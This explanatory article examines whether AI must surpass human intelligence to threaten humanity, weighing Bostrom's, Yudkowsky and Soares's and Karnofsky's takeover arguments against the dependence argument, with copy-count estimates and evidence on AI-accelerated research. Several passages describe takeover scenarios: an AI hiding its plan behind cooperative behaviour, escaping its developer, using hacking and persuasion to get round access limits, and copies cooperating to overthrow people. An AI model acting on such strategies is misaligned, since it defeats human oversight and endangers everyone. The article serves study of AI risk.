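# Whether AI must be smarter than people to be dangerous, and how far it depends on them

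## Levels of AI ability and kinds of catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human thought, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Some researchers have warned for decades that it could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Company leaders and politicians have since joined them, but other experts think the warning is far-fetched. Much of the dispute is about whether an AI system would have to surpass human intelligence to do damage on that scale. Experts also disagree about whether AI's need for people, who make its chips, repair its power lines and tell it what to do, would prevent the worst outcomes.

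"Intelligence" and "catastrophe" can each mean several things, so two people who seem to disagree about AI may be thinking of different machines or different disasters.

### Three levels of ability

Specialised AI exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player but can do nothing else. Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person could do remotely at a computer, such as bookkeeping, legal research or running a project by email. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains.

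Many writers call the middle level artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about what it means. Ajeya Cotra, who researches whether AI could take over the world, compares two definitions in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia defines it as AI that can match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that needed constant supervision might meet Wikipedia's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires autonomy. Around the start of 2026, one commentator said that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, was already AGI or close to it. Cotra, who tries to avoid the term, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

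"Superintelligence" is also ambiguous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds across all domains, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. These standards are very different, since an AI better than any single general, chemist or diplomat would still face millions of them working together. Usage in Washington is even looser, because President Trump directed the administration in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" for all AI, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

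### Why one scale fits real systems badly

In the AI systems of late 2026, abilities do not rise together, although a scale with three levels assumes that they do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Experts using computer proof checkers certified the formal version, which is about 17 million lines long, within a day, but no human yet fully understands the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond Alpöge's own command of some of the mathematics.

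That same week OpenAI published figures on much more routine work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer, finish a research task without human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

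The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect a change in what they choose, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An assistant that fails about half the time can still be well worth having when its attempts cost little and somebody checks them. In an internal poll that Infobae also describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. An AI working against people's wishes would have nobody to check its work, so a takeover may depend more on reliability over long tasks than on occasional brilliance.

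Whether such systems are smarter than people depends on the task. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI could lead to disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore look at abilities in the setting where an AI would use them. A system that reasons excellently may still be unable to plan, adapt and execute reliably. However, a narrow ability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision.

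### Extinction, collapse, disempowerment and recoverable harm

"Catastrophe" needs the same treatment. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints, and each asks something different of an AI.

Extinction means the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors after governments and power grids had failed.

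Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. A severe collapse could leave societies poor and disorganised for centuries and still be reversible. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be irreversible therefore has to explain why the survivors could never regain the capacity they had lost.

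Permanent disempowerment means that people lose real influence over the future for good but remain alive, possibly in comfort. It could happen without a sudden disaster if institutions handed one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody had a realistic way to take the decisions back. Delegation does not count as disempowerment as long as people can still change the rules or replace the system.

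All harm short of the permanent endpoints is recoverable, however terrible. Examples include a financial crash, a regional war and a pandemic that ends. An AI could cause recoverable harm with far less ability than it would need to bring about any of the permanent endpoints, and evidence that it can cause recoverable harm is only weak evidence that it can cause a permanent catastrophe.

A "takeover" can fall into more than one of these categories. It means that AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot reverse it, whether or not people survive. It would still be disempowerment if no one died.

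Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation between catastrophes and permanent endpoints into a short formula. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the chance of avoiding every endpoint afterwards were 90%, together they would contribute one percentage point to P(E). These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own. The formula is useful mainly for sorting arguments. Showing that AI could crash the world's power grids helps in estimating P(C) but not yet Q. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, which resilience to disasters would not reduce.

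### A threshold in law

Lawmakers who want to ban dangerous AI have to define the point at which AI becomes dangerous. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill remains in committee and would punish some reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison.

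The bill's sponsors have defined superintelligence in two ways. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, so human-level AI would qualify. The wording quoted in Common Dreams' report on the bill's September 23 unveiling requires a system either to exceed human performance across most domains or to have "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". An AI that only matched people would not meet the first condition, but it might still meet the second, which mentions no level of intelligence. Whether it did would depend on whether it could overpower humanity, which is the point in dispute.

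Sanders and Casar's bill would probably cover human-level AI in any case, because it would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the six listed traits include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and cites the sponsors' press release, which states that today's models can automate such research. OpenAI's figures partly support the objection.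 Agents that handle 79% of one research chore and 25% of another have automated part of the process, but the word "automate" gives a court little guidance on how large a part is enough.

A bill from July 2026 would regulate AI without comparing it to human intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

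### Training a model and running copies of it

People can shut a model down only if it runs somewhere they can reach. Developers make a model by training a large network of artificial neurons, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights little by little, first to make the network better at predicting text and later to improve its scores on tasks such as programming problems. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and produces a file of weights.

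To run the model, an operator loads its weights onto chips and gives it a task. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. A single copy needs far less hardware than training did, so a company that has just trained a model already owns enough chips to run many copies. Unlike human workers, who have to be raised and taught one by one, AI workers need training only once, and after that their number depends on chips and electricity.

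OpenAI's staff already work this way on a modest scale. In June 2026, the company's agents did less work in total than its human researchers. Help Net Security's September account, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), put the agents' work at 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Infobae reported that in October, by a slightly different measure, each researcher ran 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, and two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times.

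AI models are trained and run in data centres, large buildings full of chips that use enormous amounts of electricity and need constant cooling. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every copy of a model running there. But the weights remain on any disk that stores them, and anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can start the model again.

### What AI needs people for

People build those data centres, supply them with power and replace the parts that fail. Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra describes it, could do without people. It would be a population of AI systems that, together with its machines and supply chains, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay switched on, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the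 wafers into chips and build new power plants. No AI can do this today, but Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI will be able to within ten years.

Self-sufficiency depends on what AIs and their machines are in a position to do, as well as on how clever the AIs are. An AI might know how to run every power station in the world and still depend on people, because they had never given it control of the robots needed to do the work. A human-level AI, which by definition need only match someone working at a computer, could be very far from self-sufficient.

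AI may need people for physical upkeep, physical action and goals. Upkeep includes supplying electricity, making repairs and producing new chips. Physical action includes tasks outside the computer, such as moving a crate or mixing chemicals, which an AI can't do itself unless it controls a robot. AI may also depend on people for goals, since perhaps it does only what they ask and would have no reason to do anything without them. An AI could have one of these needs without the others. For example, it might control plenty of robots but lack goals, or have firm goals but be unable to make simple repairs.

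These needs affect the risks of extinction and takeover differently. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, which is a reason to expect an AI that seeks to keep operating to wait. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical jobs for them.

### Four views

Writers hold four main views. Some believe that only superintelligence could overpower humanity, because anything weaker would lose to billions of people who can organise and fight back. Others believe that human-level AI would be enough if very many copies worked together at high speed. Others believe that specialised AI is already dangerous enough, since a system that excels at, for example, hacking or biology could do immense harm in the wrong hands or through a mistake. And some believe that AI would not,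 or could not, destroy the people who keep it running, a position known here as the dependence argument.

A person can hold more than one of these views, and published surveys often divide the field along other lines. Amadori and colleagues sort experts into those who expect superintelligence to escape control, those who expect whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else, and those who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning civilisation. The first two groups both assume superintelligence, so someone who fears a catastrophe from weaker systems fits poorly into this classification.

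The disagreement seems to be mostly about how the world works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist and optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the language models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, though human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

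## The view that only superhuman AI could overpower humanity

People who believe that only superintelligent AI could overpower humanity argue that humanity would be a hard opponent. About eight billion people have armies, laboratories and police forces, they can unplug machines, and their civilisation has survived plagues and world wars. An AI that merely matched a skilled professional would be in roughly the position of a clever criminal or a foreign spy, and states cope with both. On this view, an AI could win only if it were so much smarter than everyone put together that it could invent technology against which people's numbers and organisation no longer helped.

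The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out most of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stated it most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both books argue that superintelligence would be enough to overpower humanity. The claim that nothing weaker would be enough goes beyond both books, and it rests on the belief that people could contain a rival about as intelligent as themselves.

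### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom takes such numbers seriously because a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary chip runs through billions of cycles a second.

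A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. It does best on problems that divide into parts, such as designing an aircraft. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, as people are compared with chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees with a million years would not discover calculus, so more minds and more time may be no substitute for better thinking.

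Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. Including the collective form makes this view harder to distinguish from its nearest rival, because a large enough population of well-organised human-level AIs would count as a collective superintelligence. Some of the disagreement over whether human-level AI could overpower humanity is therefore about whether to classify the AIs individually or as a group.

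### From better thinking to overwhelming force

Intelligence alone does not give an AI power, so Bostrom has to explain how an AI would use it to gain power. He lists six tasks at which an AI might far surpass the rest of civilisation, and calls such an advantage a cognitive superpower.

| Superpower | What the AI does well | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research | Greater intelligence, and through it the other five superpowers |
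| Strategising | Long-term planning and forecasting | Distant goals, reached against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Persuading and modelling people | Human helpers, and release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new machines and materials | Weapons and surveillance |
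| Economic productivity | Work that people will pay for | Wealth, with which to buy services and influence |

An AI need not start with all six superpowers. In Bostrom's main scenario, researchers build a system that is good at improving AI, and it eventually becomes better at this than they are. It then improves itself until it has the other superpowers. It makes a long-term plan and conceals it, perhaps by behaving cooperatively, while it gains money, computers and human assistants. It also designs technology that people do not have and could not easily recognise. It acts openly only when resistance would no longer matter.

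By then it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give it complete control of the world. This is a demanding standard. The United States did not take over the world even when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom discusses that case and thinks an AI would be less restrained than a government, which has to worry about divided opinion at home, uncertain odds of winning and the harm a war would do to its own people. An AI with a single aim and a reliable estimate of its chances might not be held back by any of these.

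Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on any particular sequence of steps. A beginner playing the best chess program can confidently predict a loss without knowing which moves will lead to it. They also argue that the losing side may not know the relevant science. An Aztec soldier who saw a Spanish ship arrive could not have worked out that the strangers had guns, because nothing in Aztec experience suggested that such weapons were possible. Today's science also has gaps, particularly about brains and the chemistry of living things, and a superintelligence might discover weapons in those areas.

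The Aztec comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec capital's population during the war. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. If a modest lead in technology, local allies and an epidemic were enough, an invader may not need to be superhuman.

On this view, the same technology would end an AI's dependence on human industry. A superintelligence would at first rely on data centres that people built and power stations that people staff. But living cells already copy themselves using common materials and sunlight, and holders of the view expect a superintelligence to design very small machines that do the same, or else robots and factories that run without staff. It could then kill people without losing anything it needed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue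 that it would have reasons to do so even if it hated no one, because people might switch it off or build a rival superintelligence, and because they occupy land and use energy that it could put to other purposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell an illustrative story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, gathers money and human helpers, and spreads a virus that causes cancer. The survivors are short of workers and hand more and more of the work to AI and robots. Sable relies on people until machines can do their jobs. For much of the story it is less than a superintelligence, so even the best-known defenders of this view can imagine a weaker system starting the process.

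### Why the human-level stage might be short

Many people who hold this view expect AI to pass from human-level to superhuman in something like a few weeks. If it did, there would be little reason to study what human-level AI could do on its own. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic reason for expecting this in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. When AI builds its own successors, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

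Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction. With I for the system's intelligence, O for the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R for recalcitrance, meaning how hard further improvement is,

dI/dt = O / R.

At first, human researchers supply the effort that goes into improving an AI. Once the AI does most of the work, that effort grows with its intelligence, and the outcome depends on how difficult further improvement is. Suppose that effort is proportional to intelligence, and that the rate of improvement is effort divided by difficulty. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves at a steady pace, and if it rises faster than that, improvement slows down even though an ever more capable AI is doing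 the research.

The formula doesn't show which case is real. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that AI would go quickly from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence, partly because the gap between an average person and a genius looks large only to other people. Evidence from games is mixed. Chess programs took three decades to cross the range of human skill, from first beating an amateur in a tournament in 1967 to beating the world champion in a match in 1997. In Go, AlphaGo took about five months to go from beating a European champion to beating one of the world's best players.

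### Evidence from inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks OpenAI's own data are evidence against the idea that AI will spend only a short time at human level, even though the rising success rates of the company's agents could suggest rapid movement towards automated research. Forecasters often track the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, this length grew much more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway progress. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are less common in real research.

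OpenAI has also published a measure of the models themselves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is the average, over all the small chunks of text called tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

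L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A lower L, or loss, means better prediction. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If L uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave a typical correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 gave it about 40%. Pachocki reported that a model with an L of about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of about 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

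*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An early intelligence explosion might produce such a change, but there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and computing investments and less to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the faster decline would end once that backlog was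 used up.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a training program rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores only 137. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls therefore does not mean that models' capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

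The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that AI's help with research now accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying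 that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic simply benefited from reasoning training later, each company sped up once, and AI assistance may have had little to do with it. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, so it and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about the months since.

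Anthropic's staff feel a much larger effect than METR measured. Those who use the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The numbers come from informal polls and could be badly wrong. But even if they were right, they could be consistent with a mere doubling. If a share s of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole goes faster by a factor of

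1 / ((1 − s) + s/12).

This factor equals 2 when s is about 55%. At that share, even an infinitely fast AI would raise the factor only to 2.2, because the remaining 45% would still take as long as before. That remainder might include waiting for training runs to finish. To go much faster, AI would have to take over more kinds of work or find ways to use fewer and smaller experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks "changed several times" during the work, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

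Google DeepMind gave a more sober account in October. It had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed by then, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for any help that AI gives in building its successors.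 The October figures deserve more weight for the period they cover because, unlike his remark, they are measurements.

So AI probably speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but a short human-level stage would require more than that. If progress stayed at twice its old rate, ten years' worth would take five, and governments and companies would have time to react. For an explosion, each improvement would have to make the next one arrive sooner, and we can't tell from one doubling whether that is happening. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

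Some of the apparent progress may also depend on growing hardware. An improved training method can help much more in a very large experiment than in a small one, so a company that stopped adding chips would benefit less from new methods than its past record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone. He expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their methods every few months at the scale they are then using, but he is guessing about their private practice and asks them to publish the data.

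### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Even a rapid rise in an AI's intelligence would be dangerous only if it also gave the AI power. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, objects in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence consists of many abilities, which different minds combine in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but nobody concludes from this that squirrels are smarter than people.

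Kelly is right that a single scale fits minds badly, as today's AI systems show. But one athlete can beat another in every event of a decathlon even though athletic ability is not a single quantity. Bostrom's list requires only that kind of superiority. An AI that was far better than civilisation at research, strategy and hacking would be dangerous even if it was bad at other things. Kelly's objection is stronger against the idea of a clear threshold. An AI might become superhuman at hacking years before it could plan a campaign, so there may be no particular day on which it becomes superhuman.

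Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that AI may greatly surpass people in intelligence but doubts that it would therefore overpower them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace argues that humans came to dominate other animals partly by sharing knowledge and building on it over generations, not through individual brainpower alone. A brilliant person with no society to learn from would achieve very little, and the most intelligent people do not run the world today. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, for example, no intellect can beat a careful child. An AI would also face people who had powerful software of their own, even if that software had no goals.

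Her first point is weaker against AI than it would be against a lone genius, since an AI learns from much of what humanity has written and can share what it discovers with every other copy of itself. It is harder to say how much room for improvement remains, and the amount surely differs between tasks. Nobody can forecast next year's weather day by day, however clever they are, because tiny disturbances grow too quickly, but software may contain flaws that experts have overlooked for decades. The view that superintelligence would win easily only requires a lot of room for improvement in one area that leads to force, such as weapons design.

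In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that society can limit an AI's power however intelligent it becomes. An operator can give a system access only to what a task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs like those that stop trading in a falling stock market. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people using simple tools at two skills on Bostrom's list of superpowers, forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

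Holders of the superintelligence view answer that an AI could use hacking and persuasion to gain power nobody has granted it, so limits on its access work only if it cannot get around them. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such limits, since an AI with more access can do more useful work, and a company that restricts its systems may lose out to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will have AI too, and can use it to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. The disagreement therefore again depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, the first system capable of breaking its limits will probably face defenders whose AI is nearly as good, but if one system pulls far ahead within weeks, the defenders' AI may be badly outdated.

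The need for physical experiments is another obstacle, and perhaps the most serious one, for the argument that leads from intelligence to new technology. Kelly calls the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism". Learning how cells age requires watching them age. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would still have to wait a day for the result of a one-day experiment, though it would experience the wait as more than 2,700 years. It would also need a laboratory, which for now people would have to build, stock and, for much of the work, operate.

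An AI could shorten the wait by choosing better experiments, running many at once and replacing some with calculation. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, whereas finding one in a laboratory used to take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had found by experiment. Calculation can replace experiments where people have already collected a lot of data, and they are unlikely to have done so for a weapon based on unknown science. A superintelligence might still invent one, but turning better thinking into overwhelming force seems likely to take years rather than days, and people would do some of the work in the meantime.

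### What METR found in Anthropic's safety case

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and in its training of the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal report, which Anthropic let them see on condition that it could veto publication. Anthropic did not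 change their conclusions.

The judgement supports the idea that some threshold exists. If models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough, that protection will end at some higher level of ability, and better safeguards or better-behaved models would have to replace it before then. But the threshold need not be superintelligence. Anthropic's models were already far better than most people at programming and mathematics, and the ability they lacked may have been one that competent people have, such as carrying out a long plan reliably while hiding it from colleagues.

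A reassurance of this kind can weaken quickly, as METR's reviews of another danger, that AI would automate research and development, show. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence indicated that the model could not do such work in key domains. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

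## The view that many human-level AIs would be enough

Some writers think human-level ability would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because a developer that had trained one human-level AI could run a vast number of copies. The copies could outnumber and outspend people even if none of them was smarter than a good engineer.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He supposes that people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity and asks who would win, leaving aside why the AIs would turn against people. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so the term also covers takeovers that people survive.

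In Karnofsky's scenario, the developer of the first human-level AI can run hundreds of millions of copies on the chips that trained it. The copies do highly paid work in software, science and finance, and their earnings pay for more chips. Some of them look for ways to run each copy more cheaply. The population could then reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. Humanity would face a rival with similar skills, numbers and wealth.

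For readers who doubt that AIs without bodies could do much harm, Karnofsky compares such AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet. These people are roughly as numerous as we are, want to bring down our civilisation, and can act only through the internet. Most of us would find that alarming. But the comparison gives the AIs an advantage they would lack at the start. People on another planet would have their own power stations, which nobody on Earth could switch off, while copies of an AI run on machines that people own and supply with electricity.

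### How many copies the training chips could run

The figure of several hundred million comes from a short calculation. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, and r the number that one copy needs per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same amount of computing could run

N = C / (r × 3.15 × 10⁷)

copies for a year. In his footnotes, Karnofsky sets C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴. One copy then needs 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year, and N comes to about 3.2 × 10⁸, or 320 million. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

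Karnofsky took both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain, but neither is the report's central figure. His training run is about ten times as large as the report expected anyone to be able to afford in 2036, and the computing power he assumes for running each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central figures, his formula gives about 3 million copies. Karnofsky chose his numbers to describe human-level AI that arrives fairly early. He points out that in the report's central forecast it arrives later, after a larger training run, and that this would strengthen his argument.

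The formula gives years of running time, so the number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates on the forum LessWrong, gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. If Karnofsky's run took 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once, provided they ran the model as efficiently as they trained it.

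A smaller training run would allow far fewer copies. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and *Counting AGIs* extended the historical trend to project that the largest run in 2026 would take roughly 10²⁷. If a run of that size produced human-level AI, and each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the formula would give about 320,000 copies. The first population of human-level AIs is therefore likely to be smaller if they arrive sooner.

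That first population might not stay small for long. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to counting only the chips from one training run. A company whose AI could do any remote job could earn revenue from the chips it rented, so it could outbid almost every other customer and keep renting until copies of its AI ran on most of the world's computers. If so, the chips used in training would be a guide to the number of AIs for the first few months at most. Byrnes's reasoning seems sound if the company wants to grow and no government stops it. But once the AIs occupied the existing chips, their numbers could rise only as fast as factories made new ones or researchers found ways to run each copy on fewer chips.

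### Why reasoning models change the ratio

Karnofsky wrote before reasoning models existed. These models write out long reasoning, so each copy needs more computing power while it runs. If a copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed, his figure of 320 million copies would fall to about 3 million.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how this could weaken the first impact of human-level AI. Suppose that developers reach human level by using 100 times as much computing on each task, instead of by training a larger model. They can then run the new model on only 1% as many tasks at once, or run as many copies as before at a hundredth of the speed. Training less also takes fewer chips, so C may be smaller too. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people whose work they could do. Researchers and governments would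 then have some time to study them before they spread through the economy.

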